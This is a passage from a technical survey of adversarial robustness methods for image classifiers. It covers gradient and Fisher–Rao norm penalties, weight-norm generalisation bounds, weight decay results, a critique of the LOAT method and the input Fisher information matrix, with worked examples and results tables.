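The evidence from CIFAR-10 is weaker. At a perturbation size of 8/255, a small residual network trained with the penalty reached 77.74% clean and 39.60% robust accuracy, against 69.81% and 42.05% for the adversarially trained baseline. That baseline is poor, however, and the PGD-trained ResNet-18 of Gonçalves and colleagues beats the penalised network by 7.3 points in clean accuracy and 4.7 points in robust accuracy.

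Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also tried a penalty that does not constrain the norm of the gradient. In robust networks the gradient is concentrated on the edges of objects, so they trained a network to align the gradients of its class scores with the edges in each image. The network reached 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 and 76.80% clean accuracy. This suggests that the gradient's direction matters for robustness as well as its norm, though similar penalties on the loss gradient failed completely.

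### Smooth activation functions

Earlier gradient penalties mostly met ReLU networks, and this may explain their poor reputation. A single hidden unit shows the difficulty. Suppose the output is $v\,\sigma(wx)$, where $\sigma$ is the activation function. The input gradient is $vw\,\sigma'(wx)$, and its derivative with respect to $w$ is

$$v\,\sigma'(wx)+vwx\,\sigma''(wx).$$

For a ReLU, $\sigma''$ is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it is undefined, so the second term drops out. The optimiser can then account for how a smaller weight would shrink the input gradient, but not for how abruptly that gradient changes when a unit switches on or off. Smooth functions such as GELU and SiLU have a similar shape to ReLU but bend gradually, so the second term remains.

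Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested this by replacing the activation function in a pretrained ResNet-50 and keeping the rest of the training recipe fixed. These are the results on ImageNet, with AutoAttack at 4/255:

| Activation | Penalty: clean | Penalty: robust | PGD-3: clean | PGD-3: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
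| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Switching from ReLU to GELU raises robust accuracy by 23 points with the penalty and by one point with adversarial training, which needs no second derivatives. With ReLU, training breaks down at the penalty strength needed for perturbations of 4/255, although Simon-Gabriel and colleagues successfully trained ReLU networks with gradient penalties for much smaller perturbations. Even smooth networks collapsed without an adaptive optimiser such as Adam and a very low initial learning rate.

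Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) studied how sharply a smooth activation function should bend for adversarial training in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*. They used families of functions whose sharpness they could set, such as $x/(1+e^{-\alpha x})$. Its largest second derivative, at $x=0$, is $\alpha/2$, and the function approaches a ReLU as $\alpha$ grows. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for many values of $\alpha$ and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at 8/255. Robust accuracy peaked when the largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. The same range was best for a wider network, for three training methods including TRADES, and for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

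With $\alpha=7$, this family reached 54.79%, against 51.37% for ReLU and 51.69% for GELU. SiLU, the same function with $\alpha=1$, reached only 48.08%. Smoothness alone is therefore no advantage in adversarial training, and SiLU's small gain on ImageNet did not recur here.

Yu and colleagues trained one network per setting, but the same rise and fall appears across many settings, so the overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. Their explanation for it is less certain. They attribute it to the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, which they measured on networks trained without attacks, so this evidence does not apply to the input curvature that CURE penalises. Robust accuracy also depends on more than the activation function's largest second derivative. ELU, another smooth function, has a larger one than GELU, Mish and SiLU, yet it had the lowest robust accuracy in their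 comparison, at 43.11%. They did not test gradient penalties, for which a different range might be best.

### Training without input gradients

All the penalties so far differentiate the loss or the logits with respect to the image. Johnson and Rim showed in August 2026 that a penalty can do without this, at least for small attacks on a simple dataset. They start from an identity for the ReLU. For any vector $z$ of inputs to a layer's units, there is a unit vector $v$ such that

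$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=(I-vv^\top)\,z .$$

For example, if $z=(3,-4)$, then $v=(0,-1)$ and the result is $(3,0)$. If no entry is negative, the correction is zero. Replacing every ReLU this way turns a network with $L$ layers into a fixed affine map plus a correction that depends on the input. The linear part of the correction has rank at most $L-1$, so only a few input directions affect it. Every quantity in the correction is available from the forward pass.

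To see whether attacks use these directions, Johnson and Rim ran AutoAttack on an ordinary MNIST network for which the correction has only seven directions out of 784. They removed the components along those seven directions from the changes AutoAttack found. The attack's success rate fell from 28.01% to 9.20%. Removing seven random directions lowered it only to 25.42%.

Their penalty applies to the network's output. For each layer, it subtracts the values before the ReLU from the values after it and passes the difference through the remaining layers without their ReLUs. It then adds a random multiple of the result to the logits and penalises any loss of confidence in the class the network had predicted. An epoch took 12.7 seconds, slightly less than PGD training with three steps, while PGD training with 40 steps took 110.5 seconds.

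Johnson and Rim limit the attack to a fraction of the image's own Euclidean length. They trained the PGD networks at a fraction of 0.075 and measured these accuracies under AutoAttack:

| Budget | Ordinary | New penalty | PGD-3 training | PGD-40 training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.020, relative $\ell_2$ | 98.63% | 98.97% | 98.96% | 99.02% |
| 0.075, relative $\ell_2$ | 88.40% | 94.94% | 96.15% | 96.64% |
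| 0.150, relative $\ell_2$ | 17.54% | 60.33% | 72.53% | 76.03% |
| 0.100, $\ell_\infty$ | 25.00% | 70.05% | 86.47% | 88.67% |

Johnson and Rim emphasise that the penalty matches PGD training up to a relative budget of about 0.02. This is weak evidence, because at that budget even the undefended network is within 0.4 points of the others. The result at 0.075 is more informative, with the penalty recovering about four fifths of the improvement from 40-step training for roughly a ninth of the computation. At larger budgets it falls well behind, as one would expect of an approximation that is accurate only near the clean image. They chose their network from 25 random starts by validation accuracy, and all the experiments use MNIST. They report no results at the customary $\ell_\infty$ budget for that dataset, 0.3, where they say the defended networks keep no useful accuracy.

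## Penalties on weight norms and the Fisher-Rao norm

A penalty on the input gradient acts only at the training images, and the gradient can be much larger at new images or further out in the allowed set. The weights are the same for every input, so limiting their size limits the network's sensitivity everywhere, without computing an attack or an input gradient. However, simple measures of weight size can be large even when the network is barely sensitive to its input.

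### The product of spectral norms

A function has a Lipschitz constant of $K$ if moving the input by some Euclidean distance never moves the output by more than $K$ times that distance. The spectral norm of a matrix, $\|W\|_\sigma$, is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. A ReLU layer never moves two vectors further apart. In a network with weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_L$ and ReLUs between them, the stretching factors therefore multiply:

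$$\|z(x+\delta)-z(x)\|_2\;\le\;\Big(\prod_{l=1}^{L}\|W_l\|_\sigma\Big)\,\|\delta\|_2 .$$

The difference between two logits can change by at most $\sqrt2$ times the right-hand side. If the product is $K$ and the correct logit exceeds every other logit by at least $m$, no change to the input smaller than $m/(\sqrt2K)$ can cause an error. For $m=5$ and $K=1$, this guaranteed distance is about 3.5, seven times the usual $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5.

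The bound is usually loose. It assumes that each layer stretches exactly the direction that the previous layer stretched most, and that no ReLU switches this direction off. Take a network of ten layers with two units each, whose weight matrices alternate between

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Every matrix has a spectral norm of 2, so the product of the norms is 1,024. But each even-numbered layer undoes the layer before it, so the whole network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, whose Lipschitz constant is 1. For a lead of 5, the product guarantees a distance of only 0.0035.

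Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm, usually estimated by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix and its transpose. The product of the norms is then at most 1. In the example, this would shrink the output by a factor of 1,024, even though the network was already insensitive.

This is why a tighter limit tends to reduce accuracy. Suppose two images of different classes lie a distance of 3 apart in a two-class problem. With a true Lipschitz constant of 1, the correct logit can exceed the other by 2.12 at both images, which gives a probability of 0.89. If the product is 1 but overstates the true constant tenfold, the lead is at most 0.21 and the probability 0.55, barely better than guessing. Telling such images apart then lowers the cross-entropy very little. Relaxing the limit to 10 restores the lead of 2.12 and the probability of 0.89. The guaranteed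 distance is 0.15 under either limit, well below the customary budget and a tenth of the 1.5 that an exact bound would give.

### $\ell_1$ norms and robust generalisation

Weight norms also appear in bounds on how well robustness carries over from training images to new ones. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, started from a PGD-trained network with about 96% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 training images and 47% on test images. They analysed this gap with Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions $\mathcal H$ can match random signs on the training data:

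$$\mathcal R(\mathcal H)=\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,h(x_i,y_i)\Big].$$

Each $\sigma_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and $h$ is the loss of one possible model. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the expected loss on new data exceeds the training loss by at most $2\mathcal R$ plus a small term, about 0.02 for 50,000 images at 95% confidence. Replacing $h$ with the worst-case loss gives a bound of the same form for robustness.

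An $\ell_\infty$ attacker can lower a linear classifier's score by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$. This adds a term to the complexity that grows with $\epsilon$ and with the largest $\|w\|_1$ the weight constraint allows. If the constraint is $\|w\|_p\le W$ and there are $d$ input values, that largest value is $Wd^{1-1/p}$. For CIFAR-10 it is $55W$ under an $\ell_2$ constraint and $W$ under an $\ell_1$ constraint. Yin and colleagues proved matching upper and lower bounds, so the dependence on dimension is unavoidable unless the constraint limits the $\ell_1$ norm. They also showed that the adversarial complexity is never smaller than the ordinary one. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (2024) extends the decomposition to other attacks, where the added term depends on the dual of the attacker's norm. The weight penalty, like the gradient penalty, should therefore match the attack.

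Yin and colleagues found in experiments that $\ell_1$ regularisation could narrow the gap between robust training and test error, for neural networks as well as linear classifiers. The theory for networks is weaker, because their dimension-free bound covers networks with one hidden layer and uses a surrogate loss that is never smaller than the true worst-case loss. The bound can limit the robust test error, but Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* that it does not bound the gap between robust training and test loss.

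Xiao and colleagues give what they describe as the first such bound for deep networks. Earlier proofs for clean inputs treat one layer at a time and hold that layer's inputs fixed. An adversarial example depends on all the layers, so its features change whenever any of them changes. The new proof compares two networks without needing a formula for either one's worst-case input. For $l$ layers, it bounds the complexity by a constant times

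$$\frac{(B+\epsilon)\,h\,\sqrt{l\log l}\,\prod_{j}M_j}{\sqrt n},$$

where $B$ is the largest norm of any training image, $h$ is the greatest width of any layer including the input, and $M_j$ limits the Frobenius norm of layer $j$, the square root of its sum of squared weights.

This bound is useless as a numerical guarantee for image classifiers. Even if $B+\epsilon$ and every $M_j$ were 1, a three-layer network trained on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images would have a bound of about 25 before the constant, while an error rate cannot exceed 1. The perturbation budget has little effect on the bound. An image with an average pixel value of 0.5 has a Euclidean length of at least 27.7, so an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 raises the bound by less than 2%. The formula can therefore explain why robust training generalises so much worse than ordinary training only if robust training produces larger weights. Xiao and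 colleagues' experiments give this explanation some support, since larger weight norms accompanied larger robust gaps.

A comparison across architectures gives similar evidence. *Exploring the Relationship between Architecture and Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2022) plots the weights of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks and finds much denser weights in residual networks than in PVTv2 and CoAtNet, two designs that use attention and generalise better. This result is harder to interpret because the networks differ in much more than the sparsity of their weights.

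### Weight decay in adversarial training

Weight decay adds $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|_2^2$ to the loss, which penalises the sum of the squared Frobenius norms of all layers. *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay* (2022) describes the choice of $\lambda$ as a balance between a small value, which may allow overfitting, and a large one, which can prevent the network from fitting the training data.

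Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, measured how much this choice matters. They trained a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and kept the checkpoint with the best accuracy under PGD-10:

| Training | Weight decay | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 0.0001 | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| PGD training | 0.0002 | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
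| PGD training | 0.0005 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| TRADES | 0.0002 | 85.17% | 54.58% | 51.54% |
| TRADES | 0.0005 | 85.48% | 57.45% | 53.80% |

For PGD training, the largest weight decay gives 5.8 points higher accuracy under AutoAttack than the smallest, while clean accuracy varies by less than 0.3 points. Tuning weight decay on clean accuracy alone would therefore miss the effect. With a smaller weight decay, robust accuracy improves faster at the start, but robust overfitting begins earlier. Cutting the learning rate before overfitting began did not remove the advantage of a weight decay of 0.0005.

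All three values were common in the roughly twenty papers that Pang and colleagues surveyed. Mądry and colleagues and the original TRADES code used 0.0002, while Rice, Wong and Kolter used 0.0005 in their work on early stopping. Part of the improvement credited to early stopping therefore came from weight decay. Rice, Wong and Kolter had found no great benefit from tuning weight decay, but they tried only 0.0005 and larger values, each ten times the last, so they missed the drop below 0.0005.

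The best value also depends on the network. With the activation functions ELU, SELU and tanh, Pang and colleagues had to use 0.00005, because 0.0005 gave much worse results.

Smaller weights went with better robustness in these experiments, but this does not confirm the norm bounds. Wide residual networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's signals to a fixed variance across the batch. Multiplying the weights that feed directly into such a unit by ten leaves its normalised output almost unchanged, so decaying these weights has no direct effect on sensitivity. Weight decay does change the size of each training step relative to the weights, which may explain part of its benefit.

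### The Fisher–Rao norm

A measure of complexity that depends on how someone happened to write down the weights is a poor guide to what a network does. The ten-layer example can be rewritten with identity matrices, which compute the same function and reduce the product of spectral norms from 1,024 to 1. Liang, Poggio and colleagues (2017), in *Fisher-Rao Metric, Geometry, and Complexity of Neural Networks*, proposed the Fisher–Rao norm to avoid this:

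$$\|\theta\|_{\mathrm{fr}}^2=\theta^\top\,\mathbb E\big[\nabla_\theta L\,\nabla_\theta L^\top\big]\,\theta=\mathbb E\big[(\theta^\top\nabla_\theta L)^2\big].$$

The matrix in the middle is the Fisher information matrix of the weights when the labels come from the model's own predictions, and an empirical version of it when they come from the dataset.

For ReLU networks without offsets, the norm has a simple form. Multiplying all the weights by $r$ multiplies the logits by $r^L$, where $L$ is the number of weight matrices. Differentiating at $r=1$ shows that a small proportional increase in the weights changes the logits at a rate of $Lz$. The chain rule then gives

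$$\|\theta\|_{\mathrm{fr}}^2=L^2\,\mathbb E\big[(\nabla_zL^\top z)^2\big].$$

The right-hand side contains only the depth, the logits and the labels, so two sets of weights that compute the same function in the same architecture have the same Fisher–Rao norm. For example, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten changes the sum of squared weights but not the Fisher–Rao norm. The same is true of rescaling a single unit's incoming and outgoing weights in this way.

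Liang and colleagues also proved that, for the absolute loss and a single output, the Fisher–Rao norm divided by the depth never exceeds several older measures, including the product of spectral norms times a data-dependent factor. A small spectral product therefore implies a small Fisher–Rao norm, but the reverse need not hold. Their generalisation bound is complete only for linear networks, because for ReLU networks it contains an approximation error that they do not bound.

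On CIFAR-10 with ordinary training, the Fisher–Rao norm stayed roughly constant or fell as the network got wider, and it tracked the generalisation gap when some of the labels were random. Its advantage over the spectral norm was small on one measure, the ratio of the value for true labels to the value for random labels, which was 0.63 for the empirical Fisher–Rao norm and 0.66 for the spectral norm. None of these experiments involved adversarial examples.

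With cross-entropy, a network can reduce its empirical Fisher-Rao norm by becoming overconfident on images it already classifies correctly. Penalties on the loss gradient have the same loophole. The term inside the square becomes $\sum_ip_iz_i-z_y$. For logits of 2, 1 and 0 with the first class correct, this term is $-0.42$. Multiplying the logits by ten saturates the softmax and brings the term to about $-0.0005$.

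### From the norm to the LOAT penalty

In *Boosting Adversarial Training via Fisher-Rao Norm-based Regularization*, Yin and Ruan (2024) use the Fisher-Rao norm to study why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. Their method, logit-oriented adversarial training (LOAT), adds a penalty to PGD training, TRADES or MART.

They first replace the norm divided by $L$ with $\hat\gamma$, the average over training images of the largest gap between the correct logit and any other. With $N_c$ correctly classified and $N_m$ misclassified images among $N$, and $C$ classes, they derive approximate limits on the Rademacher complexity of the clean cross-entropy loss:

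$$\frac{(\sqrt{N_m}+\sqrt{N_c})\ln C-\hat\gamma\sqrt{N_c}}{N}\;\lesssim\;\mathcal R\;\lesssim\;\frac{(\sqrt{N_m}+\sqrt{N_c})\ln C+\hat\gamma\sqrt{N_m}}{N}.$$

They then compute the average gap separately for correctly classified images, $\hat\gamma_c$, and misclassified ones, $\hat\gamma_m$, and rewrite the limits in terms of

$$\Gamma=\frac{\hat\gamma_c-\hat\gamma_m}{\hat\gamma_m}.$$

If the average gaps are 6 and 4, for example, $\Gamma$ is 0.5. The rewriting adds no information, because $\hat\gamma_m\big(1+\tfrac{N_c}{N}\Gamma\big)$ equals $\hat\gamma$. A larger gap in either group widens the range between the two limits, so the theorem gives no reason to shrink one gap and enlarge the other.

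The proof also has two errors. First, it replaces the root mean square in the Fisher–Rao norm with a mean absolute value. If 99 images have equal logits and one is confidently wrong by 10, the norm divided by $L$ is about 1 while $\hat\gamma$ is 0.1, so $\hat\gamma$ is not the upper bound that Yin and Ruan state. Second, the expected sum of $N$ random signs is zero, but the proof uses $\sqrt N$, which is the typical size of the sum in a single draw.

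The case for treating the two groups differently is therefore empirical. Yin and Ruan trained small fully connected networks on 4,000 MNIST digits and 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, varying the networks' width and the weight on adversarial examples. They compared $\Gamma$ with how much higher the clean test loss was after adversarial training than after ordinary training. A larger $\Gamma$ went with a larger increase in loss after 10 epochs, but a smaller increase after 1,000. They conclude that a penalty should decrease $\Gamma$ early in training and increase it late in training. But width and the training objective affect both quantities, so the correlation does not show that changing $\Gamma$ would change the clean loss.

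The penalty itself uses neither $\Gamma$ nor the logits. For each image it computes the variance of the probabilities of the wrong classes,

$$V(x)=\frac1{C-1}\sum_{k\ne y}(p_k-\bar p)^2,$$

where $\bar p$ is their mean. Let $V_c$ and $V_m$ be the averages of $V$ over correctly classified and misclassified clean images. The version called SLORE adds $V_c-V_m$ to the loss in the first epoch and $V_m-V_c$ from epoch 100 to the end of training at epoch 110 (from epoch 85 for the WideResNet-34-10). In between it adds nothing. The version called LORE also adds 0.05 times the squared distance between the probabilities on the clean and the attacked image. It applies this logit pairing to misclassified images in the early phase and to correctly classified images in the late one.

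Five replacements lie between the Fisher–Rao norm and $V$:

1. The average largest logit gap replaces the norm, as an intended upper bound.
2. The average gap over all wrong classes replaces the largest gap, as a lower bound.
3. Softmax probabilities replace the logits.
4. Squared differences replace absolute ones.
5. The variance among the wrong classes replaces their distance from the correct class. For correctly classified images this is a lower bound. For misclassified images it also relies on an assumption that the correct class's probability is similar to the others.

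After these steps, no inequality between the norm and $V$ holds. With ten classes, $V=0$ both for a model that gives the correct class probability 0.91 and every other class 0.01, and for one that gives the correct class 0.19 and every other class 0.09. The logit gap is 4.5 in the first case and 0.7 in the second. LOAT's results therefore come from testing a penalty on the spread of wrong-class probabilities, and provide little evidence about the Fisher–Rao norm.

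### LOAT on CIFAR-10

These are Yin and Ruan's results for a ResNet-18 at 8/255:

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD-7 | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 82.23% | 57.89% | 53.68% | 52.00% |
| TRADES + SLORE | 82.29% | 62.19% | 53.32% | 49.77% |
| TRADES + LORE | 82.51% | 62.47% | 53.96% | 50.43% |
| MART | 80.61% | 62.41% | 54.86% | 51.65% |
| MART + LORE | 81.53% | 63.35% | 55.58% | 52.15% |
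| PGD training | 83.19% | 59.99% | 49.86% | 44.94% |
| PGD training + SLORE | 83.41% | 61.80% | 51.46% | 46.50% |

SLORE raises the accuracy of TRADES under FGSM by 4.3 points but lowers it under PGD-20 by 2.2 points. The penalty makes a single gradient step less effective without making the network harder to fool, so the FGSM gain is not evidence of robustness. MART and PGD training improve under all three attacks, and the penalties add only two or three seconds to each epoch.

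SLORE improves PGD training by 1.6 points, which is small compared with what better tuning achieves. PGD training alone reaches 44.94% under PGD-20, close to what Wu, Xia and Wang measured for an overfitted ResNet-18 at its last checkpoint. Their best checkpoint was about 8 points higher. Yin and Ruan do not state their weight decay, so how much it contributed to the low baseline is unknown.

They also tested the two phases separately. With PGD training, SLORE in the first epoch alone gave 43.86% under PGD-20, the late phase alone gave 45.18%, and both together gave 46.50%. They did not run a version with the same sign in both phases, which would have tested the flip directly. They repeated each experiment three times but report no spread between runs, so some of these differences may be noise.

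The MART results on the WideResNet-34-10 are suspect because accuracy is higher under PGD-7 (71.55%) than under FGSM (68.26%). Under PGD-20 it is 58.34%. The MART rows with SLORE and LORE show the same order. Seven steps of 2/255 are more than enough to reach the edge of the budget, so PGD-7 should normally be the stronger attack. Gradient masking could produce this pattern if small steps stall near the clean image and one large step gets past the region where they stall. A different step size or a mistake in the table could also produce it. LOAT did not cause the anomaly, because plain MART shows it too. There are no AutoAttack results for these networks to help identify the cause.

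The table gives the LORE results under AutoAttack for a PreActResNet-18 and a WideResNet-28-10, both trained with a million generated images. "Squared error" marks a variant of TRADES that replaces the KL divergence with a squared distance.

| Training | ResNet: clean | PGD-40 | AutoAttack | WideResNet: clean | PGD-40 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 86.17% | 58.47% | 54.65% | 88.87% | 63.16% | 59.44% |
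| TRADES + LORE | 88.46% | 59.00% | 53.87% | 90.67% | 63.57% | 58.74% |
| Squared error | 86.52% | 59.74% | 54.61% | 88.66% | 63.78% | 58.85% |
| Squared error + LORE | 86.85% | 60.08% | 55.06% | 89.45% | 64.17% | 59.54% |
| MART | 84.86% | 58.51% | 51.70% | 88.83% | 62.91% | 57.08% |
| MART + LORE | 87.05% | 61.67% | 51.92% | 90.18% | 66.03% | 58.07% |

Adding LORE to TRADES on the smaller network raises clean accuracy by 2.29 points and accuracy under PGD-40 by half a point, but lowers accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.78 points. Lowering the TRADES weight from 5 to 3 had a similar effect in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, so LORE may only have moved TRADES along its usual trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness.

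LORE improves both clean and AutoAttack accuracy for MART and the squared-error variant, which a simple trade-off between the two would not produce. The gains under AutoAttack are 0.2 to 1.0 points. SLORE also improves MART's AutoAttack accuracy on both networks, by 0.3 and 0.4 points, but lowers the squared-error variant's by about two points. In a longer run of 400 epochs on the smaller network, LORE raised MART's AutoAttack accuracy from 53.92% to 55.28% but lowered TRADES's from 58.21% to 56.51%. MART therefore benefits in several settings, though PGD-40 exaggerates the benefit. On the smaller network after 100 epochs, the gain was 3.2 points under PGD-40 and 0.2 under AutoAttack.

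PGD accuracy overstates robustness far more on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. For a WideResNet-28-10 trained with MART, adding LORE raised accuracy under PGD-40 from 49.89% to 70.76% but lowered it under AutoAttack from 22.89% to 9.03%. With SLORE instead, accuracy was 63.82% under PGD-40 and 53.26% under AutoAttack. Plain TRADES on the same network reached 97.69% accuracy on clean images, 54.75% under PGD-40 and 15.17% under AutoAttack. So even without LOAT, PGD-40 missed nearly half of the adversarial examples that AutoAttack found.

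## What the Fisher information matrix of an input measures

A bound built from weight norms holds for every input but usually overstates a network's sensitivity. The input Fisher information matrix $G_x$ measures this sensitivity exactly, but only for very small changes to one image. Researchers have used its eigenvalues to construct attacks, to detect adversarial examples, to train networks and, since June 2026, to score robustness. An eigenvalue can be small merely because the network is very confident, which is a weakness in all these uses.

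### Expanding the KL divergence

The KL divergence from the prediction at $x$ to the prediction at $x+\delta$ is the average of $\log p_i(x)-\log p_i(x+\delta)$, weighted by the probabilities $p_i(x)$. To second order,

$$\log p_i(x+\delta)\approx\log p_i(x)+\delta^\top\nabla_x\log p_i+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top\nabla_x^2\log p_i\,\delta .$$

The constant terms cancel in the difference. The first-order terms also cancel, because $\sum_ip_i\nabla_x\log p_i=\sum_i\nabla_xp_i$, and the probabilities always sum to 1. For the second-order terms, differentiating $\log p_i$ twice gives

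$$\sum_ip_i\nabla_x^2\log p_i=\sum_i\nabla_x^2p_i-\sum_ip_i\,\nabla_x\log p_i\,\nabla_x\log p_i^\top .$$

The first sum on the right is again zero, and the second is $G_x$. So

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^\top G_x\,\delta .$$

(Some papers leave out the factor of one half, among them Grementieri and Fioresi (2021), in *Model-centric Data Manifold*.)

The approximation can fail before a change is large enough to cause a misclassification. If the logits of two classes differ by 2 and an attack lowers the difference to 1.8, the formula gives a divergence of 0.0021, and the true value is 0.0022. At the decision boundary, where the difference is zero, the formula gives 0.21 and the true value is 0.33. At a difference of $-2$, the formula gives 0.84 and the true value is 1.52.

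Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, measured the approximation's error on four CIFAR-10 networks for changes of up to 8/255. (They are a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who proposed TRADES.) They call the error negligible because it was less than a thousandth of the largest eigenvalue of $G_x$. But the eigenvalue must be multiplied by half the squared length of the change to give a KL divergence, so this ratio is not the relative error.

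### The logits and the softmax

The gradient of a log-probability is the gradient of its own logit minus the average logit gradient:

$$\nabla_x\log p_i=\nabla_xz_i-\sum_kp_k\nabla_xz_k .$$

$G_x$ is therefore the covariance matrix of the logit gradients when the label is drawn from the model's prediction. Multiplying it out gives

$$G_x=J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top\big)J ,$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian of the logits. $J$ describes how the logits respond to the image, and the matrix in the middle describes how the probabilities respond to the logits.

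A small example shows the parts. Suppose an image has only two values and there are three classes. The first logit equals the first value, the second logit equals the second value, and the third logit is always zero. At the input $(2,1)$ the logits are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and

$$G_x=\begin{pmatrix}0.223&-0.163\\-0.163&0.185\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues are 0.368 and 0.040. The eigenvector for the larger one is $(0.747,-0.665)$, so the prediction changes fastest when one of the two leading logits rises and the other falls. Moving both logits in the same direction changes the prediction much less.

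Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged, so the middle matrix has rank at most $C-1$ for $C$ classes, and so does $G_x$. *Cartan moving frames and the data manifolds* (Tron, Fioresi and colleagues, 2024) proves this bound from the fact that the probabilities sum to 1. For CIFAR-10, at most 9 of the 3,072 eigenvalues can be nonzero. For ImageNet photographs with 150,528 values, at most 999 can be.

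To second order, moving the input in any of the remaining directions does not change the prediction. Grementieri and Fioresi followed such directions on MNIST, recomputing them along the way. The digits filled with noise and soon became meaningless to people, but the network still classified them with high confidence. Both these directions and the sensitive ones vary from image to image because $J$ does.

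$G_x$ also forms part of the curvature that CURE penalises. The Hessian of the cross-entropy with respect to the image is

$$H=G_x+\sum_i\big(p_i-\mathbf 1[i=y]\big)\nabla_x^2z_i .$$

In a ReLU network the second term is zero away from the boundaries between linear pieces, so $H$ and $G_x$ are equal there and both measure only the curvature of the softmax. CURE's larger steps can also detect changes in $J$, which $G_x$ does not measure.

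### Finding the top eigenvector

For CIFAR-10, $G_x$ has about 9.4 million entries, and for ImageNet it has about 23 billion. Its low rank makes it unnecessary to write them out. Let $A$ be the matrix whose columns are $\sqrt{p_i}\,\nabla_x\log p_i$, one for each class. Then $G_x=AA^\top$, and the much smaller matrix

$$P=A^\top A,\qquad P_{ij}=\sqrt{p_ip_j}\;\nabla_x\log p_i^\top\,\nabla_x\log p_j ,$$

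has the same non-zero eigenvalues. If $Pu=\lambda u$, multiplying both sides by $A$ gives $G_x(Au)=\lambda(Au)$, so $Au$ is the matching eigenvector of $G_x$. For CIFAR-10 this takes one backward pass per class and the decomposition of a 10-by-10 matrix. Wei and colleagues use this method to construct training images, and Zhang and colleagues use it to score networks.

Computing $\nabla_x\log p_i$ as $\nabla_xp_i$ divided by $p_i$ is risky, because a trained network gives many classes a probability close to zero. Tron and colleagues avoid the division by working from the logit gradients, as in the formula above.

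Power iteration is an alternative that works with $G_x$ itself. It starts from a random vector $\eta$ and repeatedly replaces it with $G_x\eta$, scaled to length 1. Each multiplication enlarges the component along the top eigenvector relative to the others. In the example, starting from $(1,0)$, the first step gives $(0.807,-0.590)$ and the second gives $(0.754,-0.657)$, already close to the exact answer. Convergence is slower when the two largest eigenvalues are similar. The product needs only the class gradients:

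$$G_x\eta=\sum_ip_i\,\big(\nabla_x\log p_i^\top\eta\big)\,\nabla_x\log p_i .$$

Zhao and colleagues timed these methods as part of their attack. On CIFAR-10, decomposing the full matrix took 1.49 seconds and power iteration took 0.28 seconds. On ImageNet, the full decomposition was impossible, and power iteration took 47.8 seconds. They reduced that to 3.2 seconds by replacing the sum over 1,000 classes with a sample of about 200 labels drawn from the predicted distribution.

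Which method is faster depends on the number of classes. Zhang and colleagues timed both on random matrices with 100,000 input values. With 10 classes, decomposing the small matrix took 0.002 seconds and power iteration took 0.014 seconds. With 10,000 classes, decomposing the small matrix took 30 seconds and power iteration took 1.4 seconds.

### The trace and gradient penalties

The trace of $G_x$ is the sum of its eigenvalues. Taking the trace of the definition term by term gives

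$$\mathrm{tr}\,G_x=\sum_ip_i\,\|\nabla_x\log p_i\|_2^2=\mathbb E_{y\sim p(x)}\big[\|\nabla_xL(\theta,x,y)\|_2^2\big] .$$

The trace of the Fisher information matrix is the average of the squared gradient norms for all possible labels, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities. Double backpropagation penalises only the squared gradient norm for the dataset's label. In the three-class example, the squared gradient norms are 0.172, 1.013 and 0.502, and their weighted average is 0.408, which equals the sum of the two eigenvalues. If the first class is correct, double backpropagation would penalise only the 0.172.

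The difference matters most for confident predictions. With two classes, let $w$ be the gradient of the difference between the logits and $p$ the probability of the correct class. The squared norm of the loss gradient is $(1-p)^2\|w\|_2^2$, and the trace of the Fisher information matrix is $p(1-p)\|w\|_2^2$. At $p=0.99$ the trace is 99 times larger. A penalty on the trace therefore keeps acting on confidently classified images for longer than double backpropagation does. It still fades as $p$ approaches 1, which a Jacobian penalty does not.

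Estimating the trace takes little compute, because one label drawn from the prediction and one backward pass give an unbiased estimate. The largest eigenvalue is at most the trace and at least the trace divided by $C-1$, so for CIFAR-10 the two can differ by a factor of up to nine. Penalising the trace reduces sensitivity in all directions together, while penalising the largest eigenvalue acts only on the most sensitive one.

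### The one-step spectral attack

If the attacker may change the image by a Euclidean length of $r$, the quadratic approximation is largest along the top eigenvector, where it equals $\tfrac12r^2\lambda_{\max}$. Zhao and colleagues turned this into the one-step spectral attack:

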